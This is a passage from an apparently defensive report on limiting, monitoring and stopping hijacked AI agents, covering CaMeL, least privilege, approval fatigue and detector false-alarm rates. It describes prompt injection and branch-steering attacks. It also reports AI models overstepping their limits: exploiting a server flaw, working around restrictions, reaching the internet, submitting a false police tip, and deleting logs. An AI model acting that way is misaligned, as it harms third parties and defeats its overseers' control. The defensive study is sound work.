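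Delinea, another seller, found in 2026 that 34% of organisations used long-lived credentials and 16% used just-in-time authorisation. According to O'Reilly, which reports both surveys, 74% of organisations in Delinea's survey considered permanent access for software and AI agents necessary to keep their systems running, and 59% said they had no workable alternative. Generals made much the same objection to locks on nuclear weapons, but for most firms the consequences of a missing credential are far less serious. An invoice agent whose token fails to renew pays suppliers late, but a thief who takes over an agent with a permanent token can keep stealing money until someone notices.

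## Limiting what a captured agent can do

Training, filters and short-lived tokens make it harder, but not impossible, to take over an agent, so owners also need to limit what a captured agent can do. Computer scientists were working on this problem in the 1970s, because outsiders could already trick ordinary programs into misusing their authority.

### The compiler that erased the bills

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a "nearly true" incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also recorded statistics in one of Tymshare's own directories, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there, including the billing records. When one customer named the billing file for his notes, the compiler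 wrote over the bills.

The customer had no authority over the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and could not specify which one it was using for a given step. An invoice agent that acts on planted text is in the same position, because it uses its own authority to pay an account whose number an outsider supplied.

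Hardy considered having the compiler check file names, but each check he could think of either blocked legitimate requests or missed some other sensitive file. He preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and permit its use. The customer would have had to supply a capability for the file that was to receive his notes. He had none for the billing file, so the compiler would not have needed to recognise a suspicious request.

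### Least privilege

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its present task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. Testers had found ways into many different computer systems, and nobody knew how to build one without flaws, so designers had to make flaws rarer and less serious. Two of the paper's other principles also apply to agents. A system should forbid whatever nobody has expressly permitted, and where possible it should require two keys held by different people, so that deceiving one of them isn't enough.

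An agent's owner has even more reason to assume that deception will sometimes succeed, since attacks adapted to their targets have beaten most of the published defences that researchers tested. Least privilege reduces the harm a successful attack does, which is the last term in the formula for risk per trip. Suppose one attack in 100 succeeds, and the attacker then takes the full $1 million the agent can pay out in a job. Each attack costs the owner $10,000 on average. Training that halves the success rate cuts this to $5,000, while a limit of $50,000 per job cuts it to $500. Even if someone finds an attack that always works, the limit keeps the loss to $50,000 per job.

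A limit on an agent's payments has to cover the total for the whole job. In simulations described in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), attackers who split a payment into small pieces always succeeded without a limit on the total and never succeeded with one.

Limiting an agent's access is hard mainly because it requires knowing in advance what the job needs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions its holder is authorised to take. A narrowly scoped token or a broker can enforce limits on those actions, but somebody has to set the limits. This is fairly easy for an agent that pays invoices and much harder for an assistant that does whatever its user asks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, a system that adjusts an agent's access to tools as it works. Progent became much less useful when the agent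 had many tools, because it was difficult to set accurate rules for all of them.

### How CaMeL handles a request

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that works out what a job needs from the user's request before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. CaMeL builds on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two models. A privileged model plans the work and never sees untrusted material, and a quarantined model reads that material but has no tools. CaMeL adds labels recording where each piece of data came from and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026).

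Suppose an employee asks an agent to send the budget file to the colleague whom the meeting notes name as its reviewer. CaMeL would handle this in four steps:

1. The privileged model sees the request and a description of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that opens the notes, gets the reviewer's address from them, opens the budget file and sends it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It opens the notes and has the quarantined model extract one email address from them.
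3. The interpreter stores the address with its labels. The privileged model never sees the address, and its program refers to it only by a name such as "reviewer".
4. Before the file goes out, the interpreter applies the firm's policy to the labels. Here the policy is that a file may go only to people who are already allowed to read it. The reviewer is one of them, so the interpreter sends the file.

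The labels might look like this:

| Data | Origin | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting notes | A shared document that everyone at the meeting can edit | Everyone at the meeting |
| Reviewer's address | The quarantined model's reading of the notes | Everyone at the meeting |
| Budget file | The finance department's folder | The finance team, including the reviewer |

Suppose an outsider has planted text in the notes to make the agent send him the firm's contracts. The text may fool the quarantined model, but that model can only return an address, and no step in the program opens the contracts, so the attack fails however persuasive the text is. The outsider might instead get the quarantined model to return his own address, but the policy would then block the transfer because he isn't allowed to read the budget.

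The attacker could still make the model return the address of someone else on the finance team, which would send the file to the wrong colleague. CaMeL is therefore strong against hijacking, but its protection against diversion is only as good as the firm's policies. The invoice agent would need a policy requiring bank details to come from the firm's own records and never from an email.

### Test results and lost work

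CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in standard tests, but agents complete fewer tasks with it. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, put its completion rate on the AgentDojo test at 67%. In a later comparison in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it finished only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw, the design that the comparison was meant to promote, finished 59 and let a few attacks through. The comparison required adapting CaMeL's published code, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

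*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tests CaMeL on systems in which a central agent gives parts of a job to specialised agents. It also tests multi-CaMeL, its own extension of CaMeL, which controls how agents pass information to each other. The table shows how often attacks succeeded out of 949 attempts per model and set-up.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
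|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate for those two by less than one additional point. Planning without seeing the data takes skill, so the drop will probably keep shrinking as models improve.

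With the strongest models, an owner who used CaMeL would lose about 13 tasks in every 100 to prevent attacks that seldom or never worked in the test. But those attacks were not designed to beat these models, and adapted attacks have often raised low success rates dramatically. Clever wording should help an attacker much less against CaMeL, because its protection of the plan doesn't depend on a model recognising the attack. An owner has good reason to accept losing those tasks if the agent can move a lot of money, but not if it only sorts newsletters.

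The loss of usefulness is greater when an agent can't plan its work in advance. According to Li and colleagues, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing something new. They built 60 tasks that all require such changes and put helpful instructions in the material the agent reads, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. CaMeL's usefulness fell sharply on these tasks because preventing planted text from changing the plan also prevents legitimate instructions from changing it.

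Agents that operate a computer through its screen face this problem constantly. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the privileged model writes a plan with branches for everything the agent might encounter, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo. The design kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance when a task counted as done if any of five attempts succeeded, but 28% on the first attempt. It also processed nearly twice as much text as an unprotected agent.

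An agent that works through a command line is harder still to restrict. In *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a simplified version of CaMeL's checks produced no clear drop in successful attacks on such agents. The agents had one tool, which ran any command they wrote. A rule that allows or forbids sending email is easy to apply when email has its own tool, but much harder when a command could do almost anything. Nguyen and colleagues did not test CaMeL's full design, so this result is only weak evidence about it.

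### What CaMeL does not cover

CaMeL trusts the user's request completely. If an outsider has taken over the employee's account, he can write the request himself, and the privileged model will plan how to carry it out. CaMeL also trusts any text that the employee copies from a web page into a request. Tallam and Miller add that CaMeL does not inspect the agent's final answer. A summary of a malicious document can therefore repeat the document's false instructions to the employee, who may follow them.

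Outsiders can also exploit choices that the plan leaves open. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated an attack they call branch steering, in which a false button in an advertisement can cause the quarantined model to output something untrue about the screen, sending the agent down a branch that suits the attacker. Their attacks got past both of the extra checks they tried, which were comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and using a second model. The attacker can only choose among branches that already exist, but a plan with more branches gives him more options.

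Information can also leak without anyone sending it. For instance, if an agent repeats a visible action once for each unit of a secret number, anyone who can count the actions learns the number. Tallam and Miller suggest limiting such repetition, but each such restriction makes the agent slower or less flexible. The policies also need upkeep, and a firm with hundreds of tools may end up with hundreds of small policy programs that only a few people understand.

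The protection can also fail when agents work together, even if CaMeL protects each one. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with a central agent that got information about job applicants from a database agent, summarised it, and asked a third agent to email the summary to a colleague. Someone had planted an instruction in the database. The database agent and the central agent treated it as data, but the central agent then put the summary, with the instruction still in it, inside its request to the third agent. The third agent trusted the whole request and also emailed the summary to an outsider. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending the request and the data separately.

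### Simpler designs and later ones

Many agents do not need anything as elaborate as CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The examples below apply these designs to the invoice agent.

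| Design | How the invoice agent would work | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a few fixed actions and never sees the results | Misuse one of those actions, if he can write the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of steps before it opens any email | Change the content of a step, such as the text of a reply |
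| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and answers only whether it contains an invoice | Get his own email counted as an invoice |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads emails without tools | Falsify a value that the plan uses |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the whole job, as in CaMeL | Falsify a value that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The harness deletes the user's request once the model has acted on it | Influence the first action, but not the reply |

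All six deliberately make the agent less versatile. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models. A firm that only needs an agent to pay its invoices loses little from the reduced versatility.

Later designs are meant to recover some of the lost flexibility. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, which also labels data but lets the model plan one step at a time while hiding untrusted results from it. The paper reports a modest loss of usefulness on AgentDojo. When Foerster and colleagues adapted FIDES to operate a computer, it completed about as many tasks within five attempts as their version of CaMeL. But it processed almost 30 times as much text as an unprotected agent, because it called the planning model again at every step.

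CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before the agent starts. In one of their examples, a security team requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL might detect the missing approval only at the last step, after hours of work. CaMeLoT rejects the plan at the start and reports the problem to the privileged model, which can then add the missing step. CaMeLoT has to simplify loops to make this check possible, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

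### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simple test. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy material.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision, such as human approval of its actions.

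The invoice agent has all three, since it reads suppliers' emails, opens contracts and pays money. Its owner could remove the first by accepting emails only from known suppliers, although an attacker may have taken over a supplier's mailbox. The owner could also restrict the third by having an employee approve the payments the agent prepares. Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session. For example, it could research on the open web first and gain access to internal files only after losing its ability to send anything out.

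Meta published no measurements of how much the rule reduces risk, but a developer can apply it in an afternoon, before writing any policies. The rule is crude because it treats each property as present or absent. An agent that can read one harmless calendar counts as having access to private data, just like one that can read every contract. Meta therefore presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

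It also says that the rule does not cover cases where an agent gives an attacker new abilities. The rule allows an agent with no private data to read web pages and send requests to other computers. If the agent's model is good at breaking into networks, someone who captures the agent could use it to attack other people's systems. Limiting the agent's access to its owner's data would not protect those systems.

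### Asking a person first

Several of these designs rely on a person when their automatic rules don't settle what to do. CaMeL, for instance, needs the user's confirmation to continue after it blocks a step, according to *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026). Confirmation restores part of the guardian's role. An employee who must approve each payment can refuse a bad one and phone the supplier about new bank details. But she does not deter an attacker who never sees her, and she notices only what appears on her screen.

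Research on ordinary software gives little reason to expect people to review an agent's actions carefully before approving them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reviews studies showing that few people read or understand the permissions an app requests at installation, and that people tend to accept anything that looks like a familiar consent box. An agent's actions can be harder still to judge, because the approver may need to know what the agent did earlier. Sending a file to a colleague looks harmless unless the approver knows that the agent copied confidential figures into it ten steps before.

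User reports show the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent acted without review, in some cases because users had turned off the prompts rather than answer hundreds in a session. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt was uninformative. For example, it might show a short command but not what the command would do to the user's files. The reports show ways approval can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does, because they presumably omit most cases in which someone read the prompt and said no.

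Developers can also mistake a habit of approving for growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may instead reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. A tool that grants wider permissions because its user always says yes could therefore be giving the agent more access when the user is paying less attention.

Asking for approval less often helps if the remaining requests are the important ones. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, designs that tie each approval to a specific effect completed all 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. The approvers were simulated, so the result measures how often people would be prompted, not how well they would respond. An employee whose agent does 40 tasks a day would get 30 prompts. If one task in 10,000 contained an attack that reached her screen,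 she would see one bad request in about 7,500, or roughly one every 250 working days, and few people stay alert for something that rare.

Firms can measure whether their reviewers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject or edit a proposal. It also suggests sending reviewers some deliberately wrong proposals, with the action blocked so a careless approval does no harm. These tests solve part of the rarity problem, because a reviewer who expects a few false invoices every week has a reason to keep looking. If the tests show that a reviewer approves everything, the firm should treat the agent as unsupervised.

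Software can instead decide which actions need a person's approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared ways of handling approval and found that only one, screening each action by its risk, was claimed by its developers to offer both little approval fatigue and high security. No commercial product was using it in May 2026. Claude Code's automatic safety check, which Johann Rehberger's attack usually got past, has a similar aim. A fixed rule that requires a person's approval for payments above a set amount and other actions that are hard to undo is cruder but harder to manipulate.

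The approval screen must also get its information from somewhere other than the agent, because a hijacked agent could write a false description of its own payment and mislead the employee who approves it. The payments system should show the account, the amount, and whether the firm has paid that account before.

### Skills that no one can revoke

None of these limits changes the model's skills, which remain even after the owner has revoked every credential. In 2026, developers tried to limit hacking skill in particular by removing material from training, restricting who could use the model, and sending risky requests to a weaker model.

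Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the increase. A model that is good at programming and reasoning can probably work out much of what the missing material would have taught it.

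Removal still applies after an agent is captured. An outsider who hijacks an agent running on Kimi, steals its owner's login or downloads the model gets the same reduced skill. But the model still passes most of the test, and a captured agent with web access could look up some of what its model never learned. Moonshot also made the model's weights public in November, so anyone with enough computing power can try to train the skill back in. Removal also doesn't stop a captured agent from misusing its payment rights.

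When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it restricted access, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. If the trend continued, restricting the model would have given defenders roughly seven months before others had similar tools.

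Restricting access to approved organisations keeps the model away from strangers but offers almost no protection once an outsider captures an approved organisation's agent. The agent already has access, so the outsider can use the model's full capabilities through it. He may also find details of flaws that the organisation has not yet fixed. Restriction reduces the number of agents worth capturing. Anthropic can also end the outsider's use of the model by closing the organisation's account once it learns of the takeover, because it did not release the weights.

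In June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. According to the announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. This control depends on what someone asks for, so it can still work when the request comes from a captured agent with a genuine login. An outsider who openly asks for help with a break-in would get the weaker model's answer.

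An attacker who captures an agent would do better with requests that resemble ordinary work. Defenders and attackers both look for flaws in software, and an attacker can divide a job into parts that each seem harmless. The safeguards have to balance missed attacks against false alarms. If they are too sensitive, security staff get weaker help with legitimate work. If a developer exempts trusted customers to avoid this, anyone who captures one of those customers' agents gets the exemption too.

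Of the three measures, the routing is the closest to a permissive action link, the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, because the skill stays in the model and something outside the model decides whether to allow its use. But a permissive action link needs a code that a thief does not have, while the safeguards have to judge a request by its content. A developer could require a person to separately approve the most dangerous uses, but this would slow down defenders in an emergency.

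An owner can also apply least privilege to skills by choosing a model that lacks skills the job doesn't need. An agent that pays invoices, for example, doesn't need to know how to break into networks. However, the models with the least hacking skill are often older or cheaper, and some of those are easier to hijack. For the invoice agent, whose main danger is a false payment, resistance to planted text should usually come first. For an agent that can send requests to any computer on the internet, the owner should give more weight to what an attacker could do with the model.

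## Noticing a takeover and stopping the agent safely

A spending limit or a design like CaMeL reduces what a captured agent can do, but the attacker keeps whatever access remains until someone notices the takeover and cuts it off. Software can monitor an agent for signs of takeover, and in recent tests the better monitors caught most hijacks. They also raised many false alarms, so an owner who shut the agent down at every alarm would lose a lot of legitimate work. Owners need a quick way to check alarms and a way to stop the agent that does little harm when the alarm is false.

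### Signs of a takeover

The clearest sign of a takeover is an action that doesn't fit the task. An invoice agent has no reason to open personnel files, so an attempt to open them is suspicious even if its permissions allow it. Unusual destinations and volumes are also signs, such as a payment to an account the firm has never used, or 4,000 contract downloads in a day when the work requires 40. The agent's credentials may also be used from a new place, such as a rented server in another country.

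Different kinds of seizure leave different signs. Someone who steals a key usually uses it from their own computer, so checking where requests come from can expose the theft. The same check won't detect a hijacking, because the agent sends the attacker's requests from its usual machine. Diversion is the hardest to spot. When the agent pays a genuine invoice into a false supplier's account, the amount and date are normal and only the account number is new.

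The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checking whether an agent does what it reports doing, and comparing its behaviour with a baseline of what is normal for it. If the agent departs from the baseline, they recommend pausing it or raising an alert. The residents Reynald interviewed in The Hague relied on familiarity in a similar way. But a baseline is weak against an impostor who uses the agent's identity and stays within its usual range of behaviour. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, then approves payments with the agent's rights. The logs look legitimate, which delays discovery.

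An agent can also depart from its task without being hijacked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI's own agents coordinated the break-in at Hugging Face over several days. A monitor that looks only for planted text or stolen keys would miss such a case, so owners should also compare the agent's actions with its task.

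### Records the agent cannot change

A log helps only if the attacker cannot edit it. If the agent can write to its own log, so can anyone who captures the agent, and even an uncompromised agent may delete something important. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and has broad access to files. When someone asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, it does both.

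The agencies therefore recommend running agents where they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person approves it. They also recommend several independent monitoring systems that check the agent's reports against system logs. For the invoice agent, the payments system should keep its own list of payments, which the firm can compare with the agent's account of its work. Cloudflare used independent records like these to reconstruct the Drift theft.

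Even complete logs can be hard to use, because an agent produces a great deal of repetitive text and someone has to find the one bad action among thousands of good ones. Most firms will leave that search to software. Logs may also be incomplete, since some of the agent's tools may do things that the monitoring system never records.

### Why most alarms are false

Successful hijacks are probably rare in most firms, so detectors have the same problem as the document filter in the earlier invoice example, and most of their alarms are false. The share of alarms that are true is:

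a × d ÷ (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

Here a is the share of jobs that attackers hijack, d is the share of hijacked jobs that the detector flags, and f is the share of unhijacked jobs that it flags.

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) trained a simple statistical detector on records of agents' tool calls. It flagged 77.1% of hijacked jobs and 19.2% of honest ones. If a firm runs 1,000 jobs and attackers hijack 20, the detector would flag about 15 of the hijacked jobs and about 188 of the 980 honest ones, or roughly twelve false alarms for every true one. If attackers hijack only one job in 1,000, one alarm in 250 would be true.

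The same detector looks much better in a typical test. If half the jobs in the test are attacks, four in five alarms are correct. In the eleven published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases.

They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Meta released in 2025. At each step, it uses an AI model to compare the agent's action with the user's request and the earlier steps, and to judge whether the action serves a purpose the user never asked for. The monitor's input leaves out the emails and web pages the agent has read, so it also leaves out the text planted in them.

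Another method monitors the internal activity of the agent's model. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to recognise a hijack from this activity. With false alarms limited to 5%, a probe caught 97.4% of hijacks of the model Qwen3-8B. The results depend on how the method is set up. On a Llama model, a probe caught 98.7%, but a simpler comparison that needed no labelled examples caught only 37%. A firm that rents a closed model usually cannot see this activity and would have to rely on the developer to monitor it.

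The last column below shows the formula's result for each detector, assuming attackers hijack 2% of jobs. AgentDrift is a collection of synthetic agent records, and AgentDojo is the ETH Zurich test described earlier.

| Detector | Test | Hijacks flagged | Honest jobs flagged | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model | AgentDrift | 77.1% | 19.2% | 12.2 |
| Model that reads the sequence of tool calls | AgentDrift | 68.2% | 4.5% | 3.2 |
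| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.4 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 2.1 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 17.5 |
| Probe in Qwen3-8B | The study's own | 97.4% | 5% | 2.5 |

With Claude Sonnet 5.5, AlignmentCheck raised about eight times as many false alarms on AgentDrift as on AgentDojo. The two tests contain different kinds of legitimate tasks, and AgentDrift deliberately includes harmless ones that resemble attacks. A firm therefore can't assume that its own false-alarm rate will match the rate on a published test.

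Detectors trained on one kind of record can fail completely on another. None of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. One that only counted words and phrases was almost perfect on AgentDrift, apparently because it had learned the stock phrases of the program that generated the records, but it flagged nothing on AgentDojo. New tools can also cause false alarms. When the researchers hid the names of all the tools, the simple detector's false-alarm rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7%. A firm that gives its agent new tools should therefore test the detector again.

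### Detectors that screen what the agent reads

The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested judged finished jobs, whereas filters that check incoming material could stop a takeover before it starts. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen such filters, each set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless material. They caught between 0.5% and 82.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2, which Meta released in 2025, caught 69.4%.

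Published scores did not reliably predict which filters would do well. Using BIPIA, a public collection of attacks, Mozilla.ai concluded in 2025 that the filter PIGuard was effective. Liu found that PIGuard caught 95.1% of BIPIA attacks but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, and that its training data included more than a thousand BIPIA examples. The best filter in the comparison, Horizon-Labs, was trained on material that resembled agents' tool results but shared no attacks with either agent test. All these attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapts to a filter would probably get past it more often.

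At its normal setting, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless tool results in AgentDojo, including a message confirming a changed password. If each alarm ended the task, PIGuard would have stopped 59.8% of the harmless tasks, because a task usually involves several results. Even if a filter wrongly flags only 1% of harmless documents, about 26% of honest jobs that involve reading 30 of them will trigger an alarm.

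A second check on each alarm helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it flags 80% of hijacked jobs and 5% of honest ones, and its errors are unrelated to the first detector's. The 203 alarms from the 1,000 jobs above then shrink to about 12 true and 9 false ones, but the second check misses three hijacks that the first detector caught. Real checks often share weaknesses, so the gain will usually be smaller. A person can also do the second check, and 21 alarms are few enough to read properly.

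### An 81-day delay

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. The report is evidence about how long unwanted actions can go unnoticed, but it does not measure how often takeovers happen, since no outsider had taken over the models.

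On 18 July, during a test that involved inventing and performing tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

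The gap was 81 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police described it as a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip and called it "unacceptable". Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A monitor that looked only for broken rules might therefore have missed the tip. A person reading the transcript would have seen the problem at once, but a developer runs too many tests for people to read every transcript.

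In another search, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that had reached the open internet during tests, according to the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A detector that wrongly flagged one transcript in 10,000 would have raised about 48,000 false alarms in that search.

After the October findings, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Few firms could do the same with an agent customers depend on, but they can limit an agent's access to what they can monitor.

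### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from the start of a takeover until the attacker loses access. If he acts at a steady rate:

harmful actions = (time to notice + time to revoke) × harmful actions per hour

The table uses invented figures for a hijacker who makes the invoice agent send false payments of $2,000 each.

| | Time to notice | Time to revoke | False payments per hour | Loss |
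|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 hours | 1 hour | 6 | $48,000 |
| Faster revocation | 3 hours | almost none | 6 | $36,000 |
| Faster detection | 1 hour | 1 hour | 6 | $24,000 |
| A limit on payments | 3 hours | 1 hour | 2 | $16,000 |

In this example the limit on payments saves the most, and it works even if nobody is watching.

Stopping a takeover can take longer than noticing it. In the LiteLLM theft, an outside researcher reported the malicious version within half an hour, but it stayed available for another hour and a quarter. If the 49,000 downloads were spread evenly, about 35,000 came after the report. Firms that have improved their monitoring should also check who can revoke an agent's access at night and how long that takes.

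The formula fits poorly when the attacker does all the damage at once. The Drift thief copied Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, and the false police tip took only a single form. A firm can gain time by delaying actions that are hard to reverse. For example, if it holds payments to new accounts for a day, even a monitor that reads only finished jobs can prevent a loss, but only if someone raises the alarm before the hold ends.

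### Revoking, undoing and handing over

An owner who doesn't yet know what kind of seizure has happened should both pause the agent and revoke its credentials. If the harness stops running tool requests, a hijacked agent can do nothing more, but a thief who has copied the agent's key can still use that key from another computer. Revoking the key stops the thief, though the agent may still have other tools. The owner also has to stop any other agents that this one has started and replace the passwords it could read.

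Stopping an agent should not depend on the model's cooperation. In the incidents Anthropic assessed in September, the models tried to stop the task in some cases and carried on in others. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a control outside the model for its test environments. When a classifier detects a model trying to break out or unexpectedly reaching the internet, the control blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This reduces the time to revoke to almost zero for actions the classifier recognises.

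After stopping the agent, the owner has to find out what it did and reverse what can be reversed. A deleted file may be in a backup, and a bank may be able to recall a recent payment, but the owner cannot make a leaked contract secret again. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that in August 2026, an AI assistant trying to book gym classes for its user removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. No attacker was involved, but a hijacked agent could cause the same kind of damage. Owners should therefore find out which actions they can undo before they decide which ones the agent may take alone.

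Restarting the agent too soon can repeat the takeover, because the malicious email may still be in the mailbox and the agent may have copied the email's instructions into its memory. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions so that the owner can return the system to a known good state. The owner should save the suspicious memory and logs as evidence before restoring an earlier version, and remove the planted text before restarting the agent.

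The employee who takes over from the agent needs to know which steps it completed, which are half done and which it never started. This information should come from the payments system and other independent records, since a hijacked agent may misreport its work. Without an accurate record, the employee might pay an invoice twice or complete a task the attacker started.

### Stopping at once or finishing the step

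Interrupting an agent during some steps does harm. If an agent moving money between two accounts stops after withdrawing it from the first, the money is missing until someone repairs the records. An agent that stops halfway through a software update may leave a machine that won't start. Vehicles pose a similar problem, because a truck whose engine cuts out on a motorway can cause a crash, and a drone that loses its link needs a safe place to land.

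Software can often remove the need to choose between interrupting the agent and letting it continue. Many databases can treat a group of changes as one transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, so an interruption automatically cancels the unfinished changes. Where this isn't possible, the owner has to compare the harm of each option, and the better choice depends on how often alarms are true.

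Suppose one more step would cost $50,000 if an attacker controls the agent, and 7.6% of alarms are true, as with the simple detector above. Finishing the step then costs $3,800 on average. If interrupting the step costs $500, the owner should stop the agent at once. If interrupting it would corrupt a database and cost $20,000, the owner should let the agent finish the step and then stop it. With a more accurate detector, for which half the alarms were true, finishing would cost $25,000 on average, so stopping at once would be better in both cases.

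The owner should make this list before the agent starts work and keep each protected step short. If the agent could decide which steps must not be interrupted, a hijacker could easily use that to keep it running. Most of an office agent's work needs no such protection, since little goes wrong if it stops between two emails. When an alarm is doubtful, the harness can block payments and outgoing messages but let the agent keep reading and sorting documents, so a false alarm disrupts less work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend automatically reducing an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

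### Forged and malicious stop commands

A stop command gives outsiders something else to attack. Someone who can forge it could shut down a firm's agents at any time. If the agent stops whenever it receives a suspicious document, an outsider can also stop it by sending one, without forging a command. Some of the attacks in AgentDojo aim only to keep the agent from finishing its task.

Digital signatures protect against simple forgery. The joint guidance recommends signing commands to agents and checking that each message is intact and recent. Without the check for recency, an attacker could record a genuine stop command and resend it later. Stop commands should also go directly to the harness or the credential system. If the agent accepted them from the text it reads, anyone who could email the agent could stop it.

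Signatures do not stop an insider who is authorized to use the stop command, or an outsider who has taken over that person's account. The best protection is to ensure that the command can only stop the agent, and cannot give it a new task or pass its access to someone else. A forged stop command then causes a delay, while a forged restart command could put an attacker back in control, so it makes sense to let any one of several employees stop an agent but require two of them to restart it.

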